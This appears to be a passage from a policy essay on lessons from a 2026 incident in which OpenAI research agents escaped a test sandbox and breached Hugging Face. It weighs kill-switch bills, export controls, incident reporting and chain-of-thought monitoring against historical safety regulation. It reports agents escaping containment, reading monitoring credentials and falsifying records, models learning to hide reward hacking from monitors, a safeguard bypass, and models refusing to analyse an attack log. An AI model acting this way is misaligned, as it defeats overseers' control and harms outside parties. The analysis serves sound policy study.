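| Department issues its first rules | 90 days after enactment, then every year |
| Department publishes voluntary standards for shutdowns | 180 days after enactment |
| Company reports a covered incident | 15 days after learning of it |
| Company asks the department to reconsider an order | 48 hours, and it must obey in the meantime |
| Department answers that request | 5 days, after which silence counts as refusal |
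| Company asks a federal appeals court to review the order | 60 days |
| Penalty for violating the act | Up to $2 million a day |
| Penalty for violating the emergency provisions | Up to $20 million a day |

A company just above the revenue threshold could lose a full year's income from the system after 25 days of defying an order.

The bill covers four kinds of incident. In the first two, a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down or hides its actions from a monitor. In the third, it behaves in a way its developer did not intend and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, with no minimum level of harm. OpenAI says that all current frontier models sometimes cheat on tasks, so a literal reading of the fourth definition could make a great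 deal of minor misbehaviour reportable. The bill forgives trivial violations that a company corrects within 30 days, but it does not explicitly exempt trivial incidents.

### Whether the act would cover the breach

Under the bill, a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The Hugging Face breach began in a structured test, so CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* objects that the bill leaves out the event that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out the same gap and adds that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, whereas OpenAI had not released its research model.

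The first point is probably right, but a court could disagree. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and another company's servers are not part of one. A government lawyer could argue that the exemption ended when the agents left the sandbox. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that the agents were still working on their assigned test, and that "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, includes whatever happens during a test. A company should be able to provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory without reporting every result to the government, so the exemption is sensible. The bill could preserve it and remove the doubt by stating that it ends when a system affects outsiders.

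The second point is weaker than it looks. A company is covered only if it offers a system to others, but whether a system is covered depends only on the cost of its computing power. OpenAI sells access to its models, so it would almost certainly qualify as a covered company. An unreleased model could then qualify as one of its covered systems if the computing power used to develop it cost enough. The wording is loose enough for OpenAI to argue otherwise, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack, was on sale.

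Even if the act had been in force and had covered the breach, it would hardly have helped. The department may issue an order only after determining that an incident has occurred. The break-in at Hugging Face was over by 13 July, but OpenAI had no way of noticing quickly that something was wrong, and it did not connect the break-in with its own agents until a week later. It would then have had until 4 August to file a report, but it disclosed the breach publicly on 21 July and shut down the research model without a government order.

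*What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that Bill Gates would prefer compulsory monitoring to a kill switch because AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being turned off. Supporters of kill switches can reply that a shutdown requirement is worth having before that happens. The breach gives them some evidence. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a computing cluster inside OpenAI. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that they could also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. The agents might also have been able to interfere with a shutdown system on the same network.

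The CyberScoop article warns of a different attacker. It compares the bill with the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to guarantee the government access. Researchers found a serious flaw in that access within a year. The article argues that a compulsory switch would similarly give criminals and hostile states a target, and would discourage foreign governments from relying on American AI. The comparison is imperfect, as the article partly admits. The Clipper Chip gave an outsider a way in, whereas the bill requires a company to keep control of its own system. But if banks and power companies come to depend on these models, an attacker who triggered a shutdown would do serious damage. The bill requires the department to consider the danger to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules.

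### Review, expiry and status

The bill has no expiry date. The annual updates would let the department correct a badly chosen revenue threshold or adjust the technical requirements, which is more flexibility than many safety laws allow. But the bill wouldn't require anyone to assess whether the law was preventing harm, or whether monitoring would prevent more. It also exempts from freedom-of-information laws any non-public information that companies submit. This may lead companies to report more frankly, but it would leave outside researchers with less evidence for judging the rule. The department would have to report to Congress only after issuing an emergency order.

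At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. If it doesn't, the bill's sponsors will have to introduce it again in January, when Democrats take control of both houses. In September the Senate blocked the AI Emergency Button Act, a bill from the Republican senator John Kennedy that would also have required a way for humans to shut AI systems down.

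### The June export controls

In June, a month before the breach at Hugging Face, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that in effect switched off both models. By Anthropic's account in Roll Call, the government acted after Amazon researchers found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and make it identify security flaws in software and demonstrate how to exploit them. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it had to withdraw the models from everyone.

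The department lifted the controls about two weeks later. According to Kahn and Forlini, Anthropic had by then strengthened Fable's safeguards and agreed to help create a common scale for rating how serious such bypasses are. Around the same time, the government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released it widely in July after talks about its safeguards.

The controls differ from a locked-in doctrine in almost every way. Officials imposed them after researchers found a weakness and withdrew them as soon as the company had dealt with it. The reversal took two weeks, much less time than the revision of any post-disaster rule described so far except the stability tests in Chicago. The controls may have been easy to reverse because one department made the decision, the burden fell on a company that could complain immediately, and no inspectors or suppliers had come to depend on them.

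The same discretion has disadvantages. Klonick cites the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who argues that export controls already work as a kill switch for frontier models and have serious due-process problems. The AI Kill Switch Act would at least set out who may give an order, on what grounds, and how a company can appeal. Such a law would be fairer to companies than an improvised control but much harder to withdraw.

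The June controls may have contributed to Hugging Face's difficulties. Fable was one of the models that refused to analyse the attack log in July, a few weeks after Anthropic had tightened Fable's safeguards to get the controls lifted. Nobody has shown that the older version would have helped, and Claude Opus also refused. But it is worth testing, because if the older version would have helped, a hurried response to one danger made the next one slightly worse within about a month.

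### The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure led other companies to make their own. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The cause was different from that in OpenAI's case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but that a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet.

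Anthropic still judged the models' behaviour to be misaligned, because they had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. But it found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents, whereas OpenAI's agents had tried to falsify their records. Either correct network settings or a model that stopped to check whether its target was real would have prevented the Anthropic incidents. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, got past settings intended to keep them off the internet.

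Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August 2026 (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express reported Google's in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). With four leading developers affected within months, the breach is hard to treat as one company's bad luck. But the cases may have had little in common except that all four companies were testing their models' ability to hack.

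Some accounts already merge these incidents. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, describes models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic escaping controlled environments and attacking outside platforms, notably Hugging Face. Only OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's did not have to escape because the connection was already open. The entry carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views. But researchers will use such databases to look for patterns, and if every case is recorded as an escape, they will have trouble discovering that some resulted from setup mistakes.

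Earlier, in April, Anthropic had disclosed that an internal version of Mythos gained unauthorised access. A researcher found out when the model emailed them while they were having lunch in a park. On 20 July, the day before it disclosed the breach, OpenAI said it had paused a different model after it left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. The OpenAI employee who spoke to Booth said that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. None of these drew nearly as much attention as the attack on Hugging Face, which had a victim outside the company.

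### How far the process has gone

The first of the four steps towards a lasting mistake is clearly complete, because enough people noticed the breach. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* lists responses including questions from Congress, an industry pledge, and a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence.

People have not yet settled on a single lesson, right or wrong. Most seem to have found confirmation of what they already thought. ControlAI already wanted a ban, and Lieu already had a bill. Delangue, whose company hosts open models, said the incident "proves a point we've long believed", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). This disagreement is useful while the evidence is still coming in. The first public accounts were wrong about the agents' main aim, and the error went uncorrected for five weeks. A law written in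 July around the theft of test answers would have rested on that error.

Some lessons have been adopted, mostly by companies. OpenAI has imposed stricter isolation on its research systems, restricted internet access, and put more computing power into monitoring its models' written reasoning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also promises stricter requirements on models' behaviour throughout their development. These measures address both the containment failure and the training problem, so they look broader than the response to the outage on 5 July. The federal government has passed no law in response to the breach. The only federal restriction that shut models down that summer came before the breach and lasted about two weeks.

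Five months is too soon to judge whether these lessons will last, but one decision at OpenAI deserves attention. On 20 July the company blocked ExploitGym from running at all, and in its August report it described the test as still disabled. This was a reasonable precaution while the sandbox was unsafe. But companies also use dangerous tests to find out what their models can do, and a company that gave them up for good would lose its best evidence about both the models and the new safeguards. OpenAI has not given them up for good. It has said that it will restart work case by case under tighter restrictions, and it has built a new test that measures how readily models attack the systems around them.

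## Arguments about what a larger AI disaster would teach

Nobody died when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. We can only predict what people would learn from an AI disaster that killed hundreds or cut off a country's electricity, and many of those making predictions want governments to halt the development of more powerful AI. Nobody can test their predictions yet, but we can compare their reasoning with what happened after earlier disasters.

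### What makes a warning shot succeed

In 2026 some researchers who favour such a halt published a framework for predicting whether a warning shot would succeed. By success they mean effective action against superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. They list eight conditions and consider several kinds of disaster. A cyberattack on the systems that supply power, water or fuel does well on some conditions and badly on others:

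| Condition | Meaning | Cyberattack on vital services |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event happens | Plausible, since attackers have done this before, even without AI |
| Timely | It comes early enough to act on | Plausible, since AI agents can already carry out most of an attack |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Yes, if people lose an essential service |
| Sudden | The harm comes within a short time | Doubtful, if attacks get worse gradually |
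| Unexpected | It surprises the people who need to change their minds | Doubtful, since experts have predicted such attacks for years |
| Attributed to AI | People believe AI caused it | Fairly likely, since an attack's speed or a provider's records can reveal AI |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Doubtful, since companies will offer AI as the defence |
| Response ready | Advocates have a workable policy prepared | Left out, since it depends little on the type of event |

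How strongly a disaster impresses people depends more on how much it disrupts daily life than on the technical damage it does. In 2015 a cyberattack cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it. In 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, but never reached the pipeline's controls. The company still stopped pumping, drivers rushed to buy petrol, and the White House got involved.

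An event must meet all eight conditions to work as a warning shot. If each condition had an independent 70 per cent chance of being met, only about 6 per cent of events would succeed. The real figure is probably higher because the conditions overlap, and several disasters would give several chances. Still, the researchers have good reason to think that an effective warning shot may never come.

The backlash condition assumes a view of what people ought to learn. Suppose a cyberattack leads power companies to fix their security while AI development continues. Under the framework, this counts as a failure, but someone who thinks weak security was the real cause would say people learned the right lesson. An event could also meet all eight conditions and produce a rule that later turns out to be mistaken. The framework can therefore help predict whether a disaster will change policy, but not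 whether the change will be right.

### Whether people would learn the right lesson

One pessimistic argument, several years older than the Hugging Face breach, is that a shock makes people more afraid without improving their understanding. Good AI policy depends on getting many things right at once, and fear changes only one of them. People who misunderstood the danger before the disaster will still misunderstand it when they write the rules, and those rules may last. The most safety-conscious countries will probably adopt the strictest rules, which could slow careful developers more than reckless ones. A disaster could even convince governments that AI is powerful enough to invest in more heavily.

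This argument overstates how random a disaster's effects are, because a disaster also provides evidence, and people sometimes use it well. After the Eastland capsized, officials learned that their inspectors could not calculate a ship's stability, and they began to fix the problem.

If Anyone Builds It accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect a larger AI disaster to lead to either little response or one that backfires. Their main example is Covid-19. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus leaked from a laboratory, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the possibility alone justified banning research that makes viruses more dangerous. In August 2025 such research was continuing largely unrestricted worldwide, although the American government seemed inclined to stop funding it.

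They also contrast AI with spaceflight. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers traced it to probable causes, including damaged wiring and a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven missions NASA later sent to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI model misbehaves, its developers typically retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. This is a good reason to expect mistaken lessons. However, diagnosis is sometimes possible. Investigators of the Hugging Face breach corrected the first account of the agents' motive in five weeks by reading the agents' records.

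Other campaigners think what people learn from a disaster depends on how well they were prepared for it. One of them imagines an AI system that runs the machines in intensive care wards and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that this will minimise cost and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another a software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have made up their minds or lost interest. People would recognise the deaths as a warning about AI only if they already knew what such a warning looks like and what to do about it.

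Birkland's research supports this view, since engineers with proposals ready achieved more after earthquakes than anyone did after hurricanes. But preparation makes a response more likely, not necessarily correct. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that some American officials already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government before the September 11 attacks and used the attacks as their opportunity, even though Iraq had little to do with them.

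Finally, some people argue that governments don't need a disaster to act on AI risk. Politicians could often wait for one in the past because their own lives weren't at stake, but an AI catastrophe could kill them too. Governments also understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one. This example is only partly encouraging, because the first governments to understand that power tried to build the bomb.

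Opinion polls provide better evidence. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier, 2026) cites a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development. Concern has therefore spread without a mass-casualty disaster, although the poll followed a summer of smaller incidents that may have contributed to that concern.

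If a prepared proposal usually wins after a disaster, as Kingdon found, the most likely mistakes are among the ideas that people already promote or have tried. Four possible doctrines stand out, though the disasters that might entrench them are hypothetical.

### Government shutdown powers as the main safeguard

If one company's AI system started disrupting hospitals and banks, and officials needed two days to persuade the company to turn it off, Congress would probably want officials to be able to order a shutdown themselves next time. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* already argues for this power. Even a developer that noticed a serious problem in a competitor's system might need hours or days to reach the right people, and governments have no system for responding to such an emergency.

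Shutdown powers can include milder measures. The U.S. House text of the AI Kill Switch Act, for example, directs the Department of Homeland Security to consider slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving essential operations to an earlier version.

Making shutdown powers the main safeguard would be a mistake if a shutdown couldn't stop most serious harm. Nobody may notice the problem in time, or the model may be running on machines that the company doesn't control. Officials might also use the powers badly. Klaassen and Frazier warn that lawmakers have left it unclear who would give the order, what it would shut off, and when it would be justified. Building the switch into computer chips would add another danger. The technology site Slashdot describes a 2024 proposal for chips that would stop working without a valid licence, and the risk that criminals would target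 a badly designed version.

A shutdown also destroys some of the evidence about whether it was needed. If officials turn off a system at the first sign of trouble and nothing further happens, they can't easily tell a prevented disaster from a false alarm. The bill reduces this problem by requiring companies to preserve the model so that investigators could run it again in isolation. But companies have less reason to check whether a model is hiding its actions if they could lose their main product by finding out that it is.

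Some companies are already investing in kill switches. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from the Salesforce company MuleSoft that blocks the credentials an agent needs to work. Such a product may well be useful whatever Congress does. But if a law required kill switches, the companies selling them would have a reason to defend it.

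### A ban on open-weight models

If terrorists used a downloaded model to plan an attack, many people would want to ban developers from releasing models for download. The best argument for a ban is that nobody can undo a release. Users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer can't monitor what they do. If a model could help a small group start a pandemic, a government that waited for proof of harm would act too late to prevent one.

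Lawmakers could start from a 2025 Senate bill, reproduced on Congress.wiki, that defines deploying an advanced AI system to include releasing it as open source. A deployment rule that used this definition would cover open releases as well as commercial services.

The ban would target the wrong cause if the attackers could have got the same help from a commercial model, a stolen one or a textbook. It might also have little effect if countries without a ban still offered equally capable models. Defenders would lose tools like the one Hugging Face used to analyse the July attack.

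Independent researchers would lose a way to check what AI companies tell the public. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model in some of the company's own coding environments, and it learned reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a task to score well instead of doing it properly. The model then misbehaved in other ways, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* describes how the UK government's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment in 2026 with four open-weight models. These models learned to cheat consistently, but the wider misbehaviour appeared only in some models and some runs.

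That difference matters a great deal in judging how dangerous a cheating model is. The institute could look for the difference because it could train the models itself. Under a ban, researchers could still study older releases, but each year they would learn less from them about the newest systems. An exception for approved researchers would avoid some of this loss, though the government or the companies would then choose who could check their work.

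### Penalties for visible misbehaviour in training

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. After a disaster, investigators might find that the model had discussed its harmful plan there in plain English. The obvious remedy would be to train models not to have such thoughts by penalising them whenever a reviewer finds one.

In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI researchers found that using one model to read another's reasoning could catch cheating far more effectively than watching the model's actions and outputs alone. When they also used the monitor's verdict as a training signal, light training pressure could produce agents that were both more capable and better behaved, but under heavier pressure, models learned to hide their intentions. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers should never train on the reasoning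 they monitor, because they will lose it as a source of information when they most need it.

Google found an accidental example in one of its own small training runs, which was not part of any product. A penalty for taking shortcuts had also affected the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

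| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. If the 26 per cent rise refers to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and silent hacks rose from about 11 to about 46.

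Google compared this with a similar run in which it hid the reasoning from the training process. That model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the silence. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra hacking, and a single small run can't show how large the effect would be in a frontier model. But the result agrees with OpenAI's earlier research. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give it as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

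Penalties could also come at the wrong stage of training. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that most safety-related behaviour in Gemini models seems to come from their initial training on text and from later training on example answers. The stage when developers reward and penalise a model's own attempts seems to matter less. The researchers warn that this may not be true of other companies' models.

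This doctrine would damage the evidence more directly than the other three. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach learned what the agents were trying to do partly from the agents' written reasoning. If developers had trained those agents to keep such thoughts out of the text, the same attack might have looked like an innocent mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that if developers use a model's reasoning to start training its successor, the successor could partly inherit the habit of hiding its thoughts. Anthropic did not rely much on written reasoning in its risk report, so its accidental training against that reasoning did less harm than it would have at a company that relied on it more.

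### A hands-off rule after an alarm judged false

People can also draw a mistaken lesson when a feared disaster doesn't happen. Suppose a government shuts down a popular model because it fears a cyberattack, thousands of businesses lose access for a month, and no attack happens. Legislators might then forbid officials to restrict any AI model until it has caused harm.

The closest real case is the June export controls on two Anthropic models, which Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called unprecedented. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's objection that the government has no coherent legal standard for using such power. This is a good argument for limiting that power, because officials who don't have to meet a standard will sometimes shut down a safe product, and its users will bear much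 of the harm.

However, nobody has shown that the June alarm was false. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who based the decision to lift the restrictions on the risks "now presented" by the models. Anthropic had strengthened Fable's safeguards by then. The danger may have been real until the company reduced it, or small from the start.

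A long series of alarms without a disaster wouldn't prove that the precautions were a mistake. If each shutdown costs $1 billion, and one in twenty prevents a disaster that would have cost $50 billion, nineteen out of twenty will look like an overreaction, but the twenty together will cost $20 billion and save $50 billion. If only one in a hundred prevented such a disaster, the shutdowns would cost twice as much as they saved. Whether the policy is worthwhile therefore depends on how often a shutdown prevents a disaster, which officials can estimate only by investigating each alarm carefully.

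A hands-off rule would make those investigations less likely. Officials who couldn't act on a warning would have little reason to test models before release, and companies would have little reason to tell them about bad results. The country would then learn about dangerous models mainly from the harm they did.

### How far the wildfire comparison holds

Some of the wildfire history applies to AI. People blame a manager who tolerates a small danger that then grows, but rarely one whose precautions slowly make things worse. A rule that covers everyone removes the exceptions that could show it is wrong. When developers penalise the misbehaviour they can see, the misbehaviour that remains is harder to detect, much as the fires that escape early suppression are mostly severe.

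But the comparison fails because a mild fire burns fuel, which makes the next fire in the same place less severe, while a small AI accident makes a larger one less likely only if people learn from it and change something. The wildfire case is therefore no reason to let AI systems do a little harm now and then. Developers could learn many of the same things from tests that hurt no one, provided they keep the tests contained.

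AI also changes much faster than a forest. A rule that makes sense this year may target a kind of model that hardly anyone uses in three years. For example, *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* relays a news report that OpenAI is using a technique called recurrent depth, which can make a model's written reasoning less faithful to how it reaches its answers. The report said that this had not caused a problem in practice with OpenAI's Astra model. If that changed, a law that relied on companies reading their models' reasoning could stay in force after the reasoning stopped being informative. Rapid change may bring evidence against a bad rule sooner, but it doesn't make legislatures act on it any faster.

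A fall in reported AI misbehaviour is weaker evidence of success than a fall in acres burned. A model in training can change in exactly the way that defeats a monitor, while a forest doesn't adapt to conceal smoke from a lookout. A company can also redefine what it counts as an incident. Some AI disasters might leave a country with nobody able to revise the rules, which a forest fire can't do.

The number of regulators is a more hopeful difference. The Forest Service dominated fire policy in the American West, whereas many national and state governments are now making rules for AI. If they try different rules, researchers can compare the results, as foresters in the South could compare burned and unburned land.

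Congress could remove some of that variety. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reports. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal law. States could then test stricter rules but not laxer ones, so it would be easier to discover that the federal rule was too weak than that it was too strict.

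Comparisons between countries also have limits, because much of the world uses the same few models. In June, one American order cut off access to two of them worldwide.

### When fear of the wrong rule becomes an excuse

An AI company that opposes regulation could use these arguments to argue against any rules. It could truthfully say that the evidence is incomplete and that a hasty law might last for decades. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a similar excuse, in which people respond to each alarm by waiting for a clearer one.

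But waiting to make rules can also become hard to reverse. Companies build products and investors commit money on the assumption that no rule is coming, which makes any later rule more expensive to adopt. Waiting can keep people ignorant too, since a company less open than OpenAI might have kept quiet about the July breach.

The danger of lock-in is a better reason for choosing rules carefully than for rejecting them all. Requirements to report incidents and preserve a model's records would be fairly easy to repeal, and they would produce evidence about whether stricter rules were needed. The AI Kill Switch Act would require both, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). A permanent ban on a whole class of models needs a stronger justification, because it stops much of the research that could show the ban was wrong. Sometimes that justification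 will exist. If tests showed that a model could help an amateur start a pandemic, for example, allowing its release and only asking for incident reports would be a mistake that the government could not correct later.

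## What has kept safety rules open to revision

Some institutions routinely revise their safety rules, and several of their methods are more than forty years old. Most either produce evidence about a rule or force someone to review it, and they tend to fail when they do only one.

### Investigators who cannot punish

An agency that wrote a rule is badly placed to judge whether the rule contributed to an accident. In 1975 Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board independent of the Department of Transportation, which includes the regulators the board may need to criticise. The board can demand records and question witnesses, but it can't fine anyone or write rules. It publishes its view of the cause and recommends changes, and the department must respond within 90 days. Federal law bars the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to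 dispute its conclusions.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's work on the Boeing 737 shows how leaving a cause undetermined can help keep a finding open to revision. In March 1991 a 737 rolled over and crashed near Colorado Springs, killing 25 people. After 21 months the board reported that it could not determine the cause. Another 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing 132. Then in 1996 the pilots of a third lost control, regained it and landed, which left investigators with an intact aircraft and a crew to interview. In 1999 the board concluded that a jammed valve had probably turned the Pittsburgh aircraft's rudder in the opposite direction to the one the pilots intended. It rewrote its report on the 1991 crash in 2001, and in 2002 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to replace the rudder controls. If the board had been under pressure to name a cause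 in 1992, it might have blamed the wind, which was the other main explanation it had considered.

The US National Transportation Safety Board can only recommend changes, so lax rules can last for decades despite repeated accidents. After a train collision in Connecticut in 1969, the board called for automatic systems that stop a train when the driver misses a signal. Congress did not require them until 2008, nearly four decades later and weeks after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people. Railways finished installing them in 2020. In the meantime, the board investigated about 150 accidents that it thought the systems would have prevented, in which more than 300 people died.

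Investigators who start from crashes also tend to notice the deaths a rule would prevent and miss the ones it would cause. The board has long argued that airlines should stop letting parents hold small children on their laps. The FAA declined to require child seats, because parents who had to buy another ticket might drive instead. Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003) estimated that compulsory seats would save about 0.4 lives a year in the air, and that the extra road deaths would exceed this if more than about 5 to 10 per cent of the families switched to driving. It helped that a different agency made the decision and had to count the deaths on the roads.

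American AI companies face no comparable investigator. The outside team that studied the Hugging Face breach worked by arrangement with OpenAI.

### Reporting near misses without penalty

In the autumn of 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood their clearance to approach Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. About six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, and all 92 people on board died.

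The FAA then asked pilots to report such mistakes, but many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System on the FAA's behalf. NASA removes the names from each report. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. The system has collected more than two million reports.

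It is hard to tell how many rules these reports have changed, because NASA passes on warnings and others decide what to do. The best evidence, which is indirect, is the finding that American airlines improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious. Reports can also pile up without effect. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The safety board then found in existing records 15,214 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and an airliner came fairly close there. In 85 of these they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had the data but had not moved the helicopter route.

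*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) says that AI has no widely adopted system for near misses. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has already happened, so companies don't have to report a disaster that almost happened. They have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents.

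California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, requires companies to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The breach at Hugging Face hurt nobody, so it would not qualify on that ground. It might qualify under another clause that covers models deceiving their developers to defeat monitoring, because some agents tried to falsify their records. However, the deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and whether it did is open to argument.

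Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that broad or vague reporting duties can overwhelm a reporting system with poor information. They would make reporting compulsory for narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary for milder ones. Voluntary reports matter because automatic monitors miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

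Regulators also need to know how much people use a system. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that a rise in reported incidents can come from greater danger, wider use or more press attention. If incidents double while use quadruples, the danger per use has halved, but a legislator who sees only the incident count will think the technology is getting more dangerous.

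### Review on a schedule

In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for planned adaptation in American health, safety and environmental programmes. Planned adaptation means that an agency commits in advance to reconsider a policy and systematically gathers new facts for that review. McCray and colleagues found few programmes that did both. One was the federal limit on particles in the air.

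Since 1977 the Clean Air Act has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits for common pollutants every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee. The first particle limit, in 1971, covered dust of almost any size. In 1987 the EPA narrowed it to particles small enough to get past the nose and throat. In 1997 it added limits for much finer particles, partly because a study of about 8,000 adults in six cities had found death rates 26 per cent higher in the dirtiest city than in the cleanest. Industry groups disputed that study, so the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and carmakers fund jointly, had other researchers reanalyse the data, and in 2000 they confirmed the main result.

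These reviews changed what the EPA measured as well as how much it allowed. By changing what it measures, an agency can correct a rule aimed at the wrong cause. Reviews can also make a rule more lenient, as in 1979, when the EPA raised its ozone limit from 0.08 to 0.12 parts per million.

A deadline alone achieves little, though. The EPA set a limit for lead in 1978 and left it unchanged for thirty years, while researchers found harm to children at lower and lower exposures. Campaigners sued, a court ordered a review in 2005, and in 2008 the EPA cut the limit by 90 per cent. The deadline mattered mainly because it gave the campaigners grounds to sue. The EPA is also not allowed to consider costs when it sets these limits, so even a review done on time is unlikely to show that a limit costs more than it is worth.

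### Laws that expire

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it, so the people who want to keep the law have to make the case for it. Congress included one in the USA PATRIOT Act, which it passed 45 days after the September 11 attacks. The clause set 16 of the act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and then repeatedly renewed the other two.

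One of those two, section 215, had become the legal basis for a secret programme that collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Many of the legislators who voted to renew it probably did not understand this. Edward Snowden, an intelligence contractor, exposed the programme in 2013. The following year, a federal privacy board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The provision expired on 1 June 2015, and the next day Congress passed a replacement that ended bulk collection.

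Earlier deadlines had changed little because most legislators lacked the evidence. Once they had it, the deadline kept the programme's supporters from waiting for public anger to pass. But the evidence came from a leak, which nobody can plan for.

Sunset clauses can also end rules that almost everyone wants to keep. From 2007 the Department of Homeland Security checked the security of chemical plants that terrorists might attack or steal from. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme. One senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the department's authority lapsed even though no one had shown that the programme was a mistake.

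### Trials under permit

A government can allow a technology that frightens people in a limited form and require records, instead of banning it. California does this with driverless cars. Companies that test them on public roads must report their collisions, and the state also collects their mileage. Abraham and colleagues compared this record with a public database that relies mostly on press reports. The database held 75 driverless-car incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, and no incidents in 57 per cent of months. Reports appeared after an average delay of 170 days. Anyone relying on press coverage alone would have trouble telling whether the cars were becoming safer per mile.

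Permits also let a regulator respond to an accident without stopping every company. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another driver had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, but Waymo, a competitor, kept operating and producing evidence about driverless cars.

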